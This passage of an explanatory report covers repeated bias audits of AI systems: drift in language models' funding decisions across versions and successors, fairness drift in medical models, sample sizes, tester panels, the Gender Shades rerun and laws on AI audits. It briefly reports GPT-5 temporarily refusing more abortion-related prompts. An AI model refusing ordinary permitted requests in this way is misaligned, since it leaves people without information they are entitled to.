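The cause of the change is unknown. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so their wording can't explain it. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or served a different model under the same name. Facchini's records from 2025 also don't include the name of the model that answered, so the claim that it was GPT-4.1 rests on the code that sent the requests.

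Although the results fit the theory, they are not an independent test of it, because Facchini developed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two waves. The study also used no human testers. It shows that how a system responds to names and universities can change while its identifier stays the same, but not that the service real customers receive would change by a similar amount.

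### Telling change from noise

A model's measured bias varies somewhat from run to run, so a difference between two years could be noise. To measure this noise, Facchini repeated the September 2026 test five weeks later on every model still available under the same identifier.

| Model | Elite premium, September 2026 | Elite premium, October 2026 | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
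| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Mistral Large, December 2025 version | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes |

For GPT-4.1, the elite premium changed ten times as much over a year as over five weeks. That ratio exaggerates the contrast because the five-week change happened to be tiny. Judging by Facchini's margins of error, chance alone would typically change the premium by about 0.03 between two runs, but it fell by 0.10 over the year. The measured effects for women and for Latinx and Kurdish names changed at most about twice as much over the year as over the five weeks, so the underlying effects may not have changed at all.

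Claude's premium changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. In euros it almost doubled, from €36,709 to about €71,000, but *d* rose less because the amounts also became more variable. In the October run, the first five repetitions of each founder took 48 minutes in total and the other 20 took 18, so something about the service may have changed partway through. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether Claude had changed or simply varies this much.

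GPT-5.6 Sol's premium varied even within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so its fall to 0.17 in October is weak evidence of drift. Someone who tested the model once a year could easily mistake this kind of noise for a trend.

The choice of pitch mattered even more. Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium disappeared for one pitch, each model's largest premium across the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest. GPT-4.1's premium in the first wave was only about 1.3 times its premium a year later. Two auditors who tested the same model in the same week with different pitches might therefore get results that differ more than those of one auditor who used the same pitch a year apart. The models assessed the pitches in a fixed order, so some of the variation between pitches could come from changes during the run.

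A change in how a system formats its answers can also look like a change in bias. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that the June version was worse at writing code. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the June version had started adding ordinary text around its code. The three researchers had checked only whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct.

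Formatting errors can also distort a disparity test if they are more common for one group. In Facchini's October wave, Claude's answers broke the required format in 0.73% of cases with minority names and 0.27% of cases with majority names. Facchini recovered the decisions from all of these answers. Dropping them would have changed little because there were so few, but if a model broke the format more often, dropping its malformed answers could create a false gap.

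### When a successor takes over

When a provider withdraws a model, the companies using it usually switch to one of that provider's newer models. Facchini compared each of the four original models with a newer model from the same provider.

| Provider | Elite gap, original | Elite gap, successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
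| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Every successor still favoured elite graduates, but its overall pattern of effects differed significantly from the original's. The gap in euros and *d* can also move in opposite directions. Mistral's gap fell slightly while *d* more than doubled, because the standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000. An auditor who reported only *d* would say that the bias had grown, although elite graduates' average advantage in euros had shrunk.

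The bias took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The original funded elite graduates slightly more often than others and, when it did, gave them €30,435 more. The successor gave funded elite graduates only €9,403 more, but it funded them far more often.

Facchini's figures imply that the original funded about 62% of elite graduates and 56% of other founders, an impact ratio of 0.89. The successor funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If the four-fifths rule covered university background, the original would pass and the successor would fail. But an auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would conclude that the bias had fallen by two-thirds.

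Facchini cites a similar shift among human drivers. Earlier research had documented discrimination when drivers chose which ride requests to accept. After ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, Mejia and Parker did not find discrimination at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons between original models and their successors. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day. The other three providers' models were tested a year apart, so some of the difference could come from changes in how providers served them. But a fund that had switched from the original DeepSeek model to its successor would face the new bias whatever its cause.

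### Which findings last

Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings that cover a wider range. They used 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026.

By that standard, 44% of the claims had expired. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had strengthened. Most of the expired claims concerned errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters. One expired claim was that older models failed to give an answer more often in Arabic than in English, a disparity that had largely disappeared. The social biases that Queen and Zou describe had mostly weakened without disappearing.

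These are trends across many models, so they don't show what happened to any one system. Queen and Zou note that an effect can count as expired and still be strong in some models. A company that uses one of those models would be wrong to assume the problem had gone.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed four lines of openly available models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, through three generations each. The researchers gave each generation the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, whereas the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a change of about 2.2 points. Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were declines.

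Fairness scores moved the most, mainly because of the stereotype questions in BBQ.

| Correct answers on BBQ | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

Anyone who chose the third Qwen model because the second had done well would have badly misjudged its score. But a BBQ score can rise without the model becoming fairer, as Deng and colleagues showed with another Qwen model. The other fairness test, CrowS-Pairs, asks a model to choose between a more and a less stereotyped sentence, and its scores changed by only about 4.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 for BBQ. All the models in the study were small, with at most about 12 billion parameters, and some generations differed in size as well as training. The study is good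 evidence against assuming that one model's score will hold for the next, but weaker evidence of how much the underlying bias changed.

There is also evidence that some biases will continue. In Facchini's main test, the preferences for elite graduates and for women appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers. When six models assessed six pitches, the elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini also cites a study in which GPT-3.5's responses to 18 kinds of managerial decision bias changed little between an early and a late version.

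Facchini suggests that models share such preferences because they learn from similar data. If so, an auditor could test several successive models as a class, and a preference found in all of them would probably appear in the next one too. This is a reasonable way to predict the direction of a bias but not its size, which determines whether an impact ratio falls above or below 0.8. Some preferences also don't last. The later models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test did not share GPT-3.5's preference for White names. An auditor has to repeat the test to find out which preferences are stable.

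### An unchanged model can become unequal

A company can avoid version and product drift by running an open model on its own computers, where the model stays the same until the company replaces it. But the people who use the model, and what they use it for, can still change.

Suppose a bank's assistant succeeds on 80% of simple tasks and 50% of hard ones, regardless of the customer's group. At first, hard tasks make up 20% of the requests from each group. The bank then closes branches in districts where many Group B customers live. People who used to take complicated problems to a clerk now take them to the assistant, and hard tasks rise to 60% of Group B's requests.

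| | Group A, both years | Group B, first year | Group B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Success rate | 74% | 74% | 62% |

The assistant is exactly as good at each kind of task as before, but there is now a gap of 12 points.

gap = difference in share of hard tasks × difference in success between simple and hard tasks = 0.4 × 30 points = 12 points

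If the bank repeated the test with the original mix of tasks, it would again find 74% for both groups and miss the change. To detect it, the tester needs to know what each group currently asks for. Gaps can also close without any change to the model, for example if one group did worse only because fewer of its members had used AI before and that difference has since disappeared.

Medical researchers call this kind of change "fairness drift", which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drifting differently across patient groups. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a way to audit clinical risk models, notes that most audit research evaluates a model at only one point in time.

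Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked the problem over 11 years using records of 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used the operations from 2013 to build three models, which predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over a decade. They then applied the models to operations from 2014 to 2023 and compared the results by race and sex for each quarter.

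When the researchers left the models unchanged, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients.

Which sex the models worked less well for depended on whether missed complications or false alarms mattered more, so a wider gap in accuracy did not simply mean worse predictions for women. In 2013 the models were already 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women, because they raised fewer false alarms. But they also missed more of women's complications. For return to hospital, the share of actual cases that the models flagged was 14 points lower for women than for men, and for pneumonia it was 18 points lower.

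The gap between men and women in the unchanged pneumonia model narrowed because its predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. An auditor who tracked only the gap would record this as progress, even though neither group benefited.

Davis and colleagues also tried adjusting the models whenever the predicted risks became less reliable for patients as a whole. These adjustments returned the accuracy gap between women and men almost to its original size for return to hospital, reduced its growth for deaths, and had no clear effect on it for pneumonia. They also made the pneumonia model's predicted risks more reliable, but mainly for men, which reopened a gap in reliability that had been closing. The researchers think this probably happened because 91% of the operations were on men, so an adjustment that suited patients as a whole mostly suited men.

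Few studies follow so many people for so long, but this one was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (*p* < 0.01). They also ran the models on past records, and no doctor used the predictions. In a hospital, a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the complication, which can make a useful warning look like a false alarm.

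Medical models in use drift as the patient population changes. Davis and colleagues cite a model that warned hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, its alerts rose by 43%, and the hospital temporarily switched it off. That figure covers all patients, so it doesn't show whether some groups fared worse than others.

Applying a model to a new population can have a similar effect. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), a model that predicted long hospital stays was 78.6% accurate on its original population and 79.7% on a new one, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The study's measure of equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, did not differ significantly between the two populations, so the evidence that the model became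 less fair is mixed.

### Signs of change outside the result

A test result can't show what has changed since the test, but other records sometimes can. Companies usually announce product drift in a dated notice, as Google did in its changelog when it switched from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8. Version drift often has no comparable record. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure, but Facchini found no document showing that a particular change had affected GPT-4.1 between the first two waves.

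Checking the name of the model that answered doesn't solve this. From September 2026 on, Facchini recorded the name returned with every response, and it always matched the name in the request, even in the October run in which Claude's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88.

The deploying organisation can more easily notice a change among its users, because it can see whether requests are becoming harder. But it may not know which customers belong to which group, and an overall score is a poor substitute for separate scores for each group. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) gives an example from models that predict long-term unemployment. The researchers kept the design fixed and retrained the models on new data each year. Overall performance looked steady enough to keep using the same design, but some measures of fairness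 changed considerably.

The paper also warns that drift is harder to detect when it mainly affects a small group. If Group B accounted for 2% of the bank's customers and tasks, the fall in its success rate from 74% to 62% would lower the overall rate by only 0.24 points. With 10,000 tasks a month, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

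## When to repeat a test and how to compare the results

A company can repeat a disparity test on fixed dates, such as every September, or whenever something changes. With fixed dates, the company doesn't have to judge which changes matter, and it can catch changes that nobody announced. But if a harmful change is equally likely to happen on any day, an annual test will find it an average of six months after it happens.

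An annual test can miss a short-lived change. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks language models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion. A week later its refusal rate was back to normal. AI Watchman tracks political topics, but a demographic gap could appear and disappear just as quickly. Metaxa and Engler add that if nobody asks a model a question at the time, it is impossible to find out later how the model would have answered.

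Testing after each change focuses effort on the times when a new gap is most likely. The usual triggers are a new model, prompt, decision threshold, language or group of users. This approach misses changes that the provider doesn't announce and changes that seem too small to matter. tianpan.co's *Production Bias Auditing* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of changing "candidate" to "experienced professional" in a prompt, which could shift results by age. Few companies would run a bias review for such a small edit, but a paired test could check its effect in an hour.

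A software log doesn't record gradual changes in who uses a system. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders propose a check that could also trigger a repeat test. They train a simple program to tell a model's training data from the data it receives in use. If the program does better than chance, the two differ. A bank could do the same with last year's requests and this year's. The result could show that last year's test no longer covers what customers ask for, but not whether one group is now worse off.

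### A workable order

Each approach misses things that the other catches, so a company needs both. It can keep the cost down by running the cheap test often and the expensive one rarely.

| What has happened | Automated paired test | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Run the old and new models on the same pairs | Yes, before the switch if possible |
| Someone edits the prompt or the documents the system searches | Run before release | Only if the gap moves beyond an agreed limit |
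| Someone changes a decision threshold | Recalculate from saved scores | Only if no scores from real people exist |
| The service adds a language | Write new pairs in that language | Yes, speakers from each group |
| New kinds of users or requests appear | Write pairs that resemble them | Yes |
| Complaints point to one group | Build pairs from the complaints | If the pairs don't explain them |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Run every month | Once a year |

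The intervals in the last row are a matter of judgement. A tool that screens job applicants should have shorter intervals than an assistant that recommends films.

The tester should compare each automated result with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version's result. If the limit is two points of change between versions, five updates that each widen the gap by one point would all pass, although together they widen it by five.

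Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Repeating the test with new cases after every alarm, and acting only if both runs agree, lowers this to about 12%. However, it also makes a real gap easier to miss. If each run has an 80% chance of finding the gap, both will find it only 64% of the time. Sequential testing is more efficient. The tester keeps adding cases until the evidence clearly favours "within the limit" or "beyond it", using statistical limits that account for the repeated checking.

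Complaints can reveal a problem that no tester thought of, but they are a poor measure of its size. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. Customers may leave without complaining if an assistant keeps misunderstanding them. A rise in complaints from one group is therefore a good reason to run a test, but a lack of complaints isn't evidence that the system treats everyone equally.

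### Measuring the change between two waves

A wave is one complete round of a repeated test. With A and B as the two groups' success rates, the change between waves is:

change in the gap = (A now − B now) − (A before − B before)

If group A's rate was 74% last year and is 70% now, while group B's has stayed at 62%, the gap has fallen from 12 points to 8 even though group B's rate has not improved. A report should therefore give all four rates as well as the change in the gap.

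Detecting a change in a gap takes more people than detecting a gap of the same size, because the gap measured in each wave is uncertain. With 385 completions per group and success rates near 50% and 40%, each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the change between two such waves has a margin of about 10 points. The tester has to double the size of each wave to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

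Detecting a ten-point change therefore takes about 770 completions per group in each wave, or roughly 3,080 in total. A single test for a ten-point gap needs 770 in total. If each tester does four tasks and the within-person correlation is 0.1, each wave needs about 250 testers per group, compared with 125 for a single test.

The first wave therefore has to be large enough for the later comparison. Suppose a bank used 385 completions per group because it only wanted to detect a ten-point gap. However many people it recruits next year, it will never have more than about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in that gap, because the uncertainty in the first result remains.

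Two waves of a test should be compared by the size of their gaps, but people often compare only whether each gap was statistically significant. Suppose the gap was 8 points last year and is 5 points now, each with a margin of error of 7 points. The first result is statistically significant and the second isn't, so a manager might conclude that the company has fixed the problem. But the measured gap fell by only 3 points, with a margin of error of 10, so the true gap may have grown.

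Failing to detect a change doesn't show that the system is stable either. To claim stability, the tester should decide in advance how much growth in the gap would be acceptable, such as five points, and check that the measured change plus its margin of error stays within that limit. A five-point margin of error requires about 1,500 completions per group in each wave, and even then the claim holds only if the measured change is zero or negative.

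### Returning testers or new ones

Inviting the same people back makes the comparison more precise. Some testers are better than others at getting what they want from an assistant. If that ability stays the same, it affects both waves equally and cancels out of the comparison. In the example above, the design effect falls from 1.3 to 0.9, so each wave needs about 173 testers per group instead of 250.

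Human testers learn from one test to the next. A tester who discovered last year that the assistant needs an order number will give the number straight away this year, and will succeed more often even if the assistant is no better. If one group had more to learn, the gap between groups will appear to shrink.

People also drop out, and those whom the system served worst have the least reason to return. Suppose a fifth of Group B succeeded on 20% of tasks and the rest on 50%, for an overall rate of 44%. If that fifth doesn't come back, the group's rate will rise to 50% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Comparing only the people who took part in both waves avoids this error, but the result describes only those who stayed.

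New testers have no experience from the previous wave, but they may differ from the earlier testers in other ways. If a recruitment company finds more graduates for Group B this year, the gap may shrink for that reason alone. Whoever runs the test should keep the quotas, pay and recruitment channel the same, and record the testers' education and experience with AI so that any shift in these is visible.

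A good compromise is to bring back half the testers and recruit new people for the other half, much as national labour surveys replace part of their panel each time. Both halves use the same version of the system, so the difference between their results estimates how much practice and dropout have affected the returning half. The estimate will be rough if each half is small.

### Fixed tasks and training to the test

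Using the same tasks in every wave makes the results easier to compare, but developers may learn the tasks. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage, where test items become familiar to the system, from staleness, where a good score increasingly reflects adaptation to a repeated test. Both can happen without bad faith. A public test can end up in training data by accident, and a company may fix every failure on a list of 18 tasks without fixing the underlying fault. Keeping the tasks secret helps, although a provider that runs the model can usually see the prompts that testers send.

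New tasks avoid this problem, but they may be harder for one group than the old tasks were. The cleanest solution is to run both sets of tasks on both versions of the system. The figures in this invented example are gaps in percentage points.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 11 |
| New version | 7 | 13 |

A tester who used only the old tasks last year and only the new ones this year would report that the gap had grown by seven points. Five of those points come from the change in tasks, since the old version already has a gap of 11 on the new ones. The update added only one or two points. If an update had reduced the gap on the old tasks but not on the new ones, the tester should suspect that the developer had trained the system to do well on the old tasks.

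The full comparison requires access to both the old and new versions, which testers often have only for a short time around a switch. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can still repeat some of the old tasks alongside the new ones. This separates the two effects less well, because a smaller gap on the old tasks could mean either that the system is fairer or that it has learned those tasks.

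Haque and colleagues, by contrast, used fresh material every time. In their pilot, they combined live news items from the BBC and Reuters with 42 identities and seven types of question, giving 294 prompts per item for each model. In one prompt, a user says that they are Catholic and asks what actions or policies in the article would affect their life. They then measured how much the answers differed between identities. The pilot covered 23 models in 12 runs, apparently one for each combination of four batches of news and three providers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI).

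Some models' scores were much steadier than others' from one batch of news to the next. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.041. But four batches are very few, and because the news changed each time, the variation may come from the stories instead of the models. A model's answers to different people are probably more likely to differ on a report about immigration than on a football result.

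The scores also don't measure bias directly. A pensioner and a student should get different answers about a rise in interest rates, and no human raters checked which differences were justified. Haque and colleagues call their main measure semantic, but their technical settings list a method that compares the words used, so two answers that say the same thing in different words would count as different. The pilot shows that repeated monitoring of many models is practical, but not whether any of them became more or less fair.

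The researchers propose asking the same question several times with the same identity to see how much the answers vary by chance. This step is useful for any repeated test of a language model.

corrected difference = difference between identities − difference between repeats for the same identity

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Without this correction, an update that only made a model's wording more random could look like an increase in unequal treatment.

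### Gender Shades and its rerun

The best-known repeated disparity test began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three companies' commercial programs that label a face as male or female. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, for whom no program's error rate exceeded 1%.

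In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three programs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate for darker-skinned women, rerun | Overall error rate, rerun |
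|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies that the first study named had improved, although IBM's program still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon's error rate for this group was close to those of the worst programs in the first test. Amazon and Kairos could also have read *Gender Shades*, so if publication had an effect, it seems to have mainly influenced the companies the paper named.

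That is a reasonable inference, but the rerun doesn't prove it. The first test didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so we can't calculate how much they had changed. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't randomly choose which companies to name, and the three might have released better versions anyway.

The rerun used the same photographs, so its results can be compared directly with those of the first test. But the companies knew what kind of faces their programs had failed on, and may have tuned the programs to the test. Collecting more varied training photographs would have improved results for darker-skinned women everywhere, while adjusting a program until it did well on parliamentary portraits might not have. A second set of photographs that the companies had not seen would have helped to show which they had done.

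### Which updates an audit can survive

Retesting would take less work if an auditor could predict which updates would leave the old result intact. Ajarra and Busu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study this mathematically for models that make yes-or-no decisions. The model's owner gives the auditor a sample of its decisions and describes the set of models that might replace it. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates between two groups and looks for possible replacements with the same gap, within a chosen tolerance.

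An earlier method by Yan and Zhang accepted a new model only if it made the same predictions on the audited cases, which in practice ruled out almost any real update. Ajarra and Basu allow individual decisions to change as long as the gap between groups stays the same. Under their method, a lender could replace a simple scoring formula with a neural network and approve different people, and the audit's estimate of the gap would still hold.

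If the owner lists *N* possible replacements, the number of sampled decisions that is enough to find a suitable one is, up to a constant factor:

samples = (18 ÷ *ε*²) × ln(8*N* ÷ *δ*)

Here *ε* is the tolerance, *δ* is the accepted chance of failure and ln is the natural logarithm. For a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 possible models, the formula gives about 86,000. A million possible models would raise this only to about 136,000, but halving the tolerance would quadruple the figure. These are worst-case figures that hold for any population. Measuring one model's gap to within five points takes only about 750 decisions per group, so a small company will often find it easier to test the replacement once it exists.

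Most families of models are infinite because their settings can vary continuously. For these, the number of samples needed depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for equal selection rates). It measures how many different patterns of group treatment the family can produce. For example, a straight line can divide three suitably placed people into selected and rejected in eight ways. If two of them belong to one group and one to the other, Ajarra and Basu count those eight ways as only five distinct patterns.

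The required sample grows roughly in proportion to this dimension and to 1 ÷ *ε*². The upper bound also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If one group makes up 10% of the sample, the bound is 2.8 times as high as with equal groups. If the family can reproduce any pattern of decisions on any number of cases, no sample is large enough. Real models have a limited number of adjustable settings, so Ajarra and Basu treat this case as a theoretical limit.

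They tried the method on a dataset about criminal defendants and one about school students, replacing a simple statistical model with a random forest or a small neural network. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 points for the students. Both errors exceed the 0.5-point tolerance set for the experiments.

The guarantee covers only the size of the gap, because Ajarra and Basu define the gap without a sign. A model that favours men by five points and a replacement that favours women by five points therefore count as equal. Two models with equal selection gaps can also have different error rates. The guarantee applies only to the population that the sample came from, so it no longer holds if the applicants change. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. With those models, the owner often couldn't describe the possible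 replacements because another company builds them.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a new audit if the model changes during the year.

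Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a tool would pass on this measure if an employer hired 50 out of 100 men and one out of two women. A series of annual audits has the same weakness, because the ratio could stay at 1 every year while women gradually stopped applying.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. An annual testing requirement gives applicants little protection if the regulator mostly waits for them to complain about software they may not know exists.

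The European Union's AI Act relies more on continuous monitoring and on reassessment after major changes. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it goes on sale. The Act sets no interval for repeating a disparity test. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

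Colorado came closest to combining scheduled assessments with ones triggered by changes to a system. Its 2024 AI law would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. The legislature delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the annual assessments and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

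The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, has issued a clause for contracts that include language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in a model's output. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias and can suspend use of the model at any time. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, notes that the clause is a deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

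Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests for bias may therefore never have anything to report. It is also unclear whether "bias" here covers demographic gaps. Will reports that earlier drafts contained "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", which suggests the drafters were thinking largely about politics.

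The clause's rules on replacing a model may be more useful to testers. Zava writes that the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. A tester could then run both sets of tasks on both versions. The law firm PilieroMazza described the same periods in a June draft as far less burdensome for contractors than the previous version.

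Thirty days is enough for an automated comparison but may be too short for a large one with human testers. Bean and colleagues' medical study, for example, took almost eight weeks. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide early access. Facchini found that providers' standard notice periods range from none to six months, so even a large buyer may have to choose between switching models without a human test and not switching at all.

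### What a small organisation can afford

An automated paired test costs very little to run. Haque and colleagues report paying roughly $8.87 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). At that price, sending 400 pairs, with 2,000 tokens in each version, would cost about $14. Most of the expense is staff time for writing good pairs and interpreting the results, and much of that work carries over to the next wave.

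Human testers cost more. A wave that can detect a ten-point change needs about 250 new testers per group, each doing four 15-minute tasks. At £9 an hour, that comes to £4,500 in pay for two groups and £22,500 for ten, before recruitment fees and analysis. A shop with a few hundred customers can't justify spending this much every time its provider releases a model.

An organization can run fewer tests by combining several edits into one release, provided none of them is urgent. It can also share the cost with other customers of the same vendor. Together they could pay for one panel to test the common product, and each could then run paired tests on the prompts it has added. New York City's rules similarly let an employer rely on an audit that includes other employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But pooled data can hide a gap at one employer or in one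 job, as it did in the records of four million applications.

How much to spend on retesting should depend on the harm an outdated result could do. If a shop's AI assistant refunds the wrong lamp, the customer will usually notice and the shop can correct the mistake, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects will probably never find out. An employer that can't afford to retest such a tool after a major update should keep the old version while it is available, or have people read the applications until someone has tested the new version.
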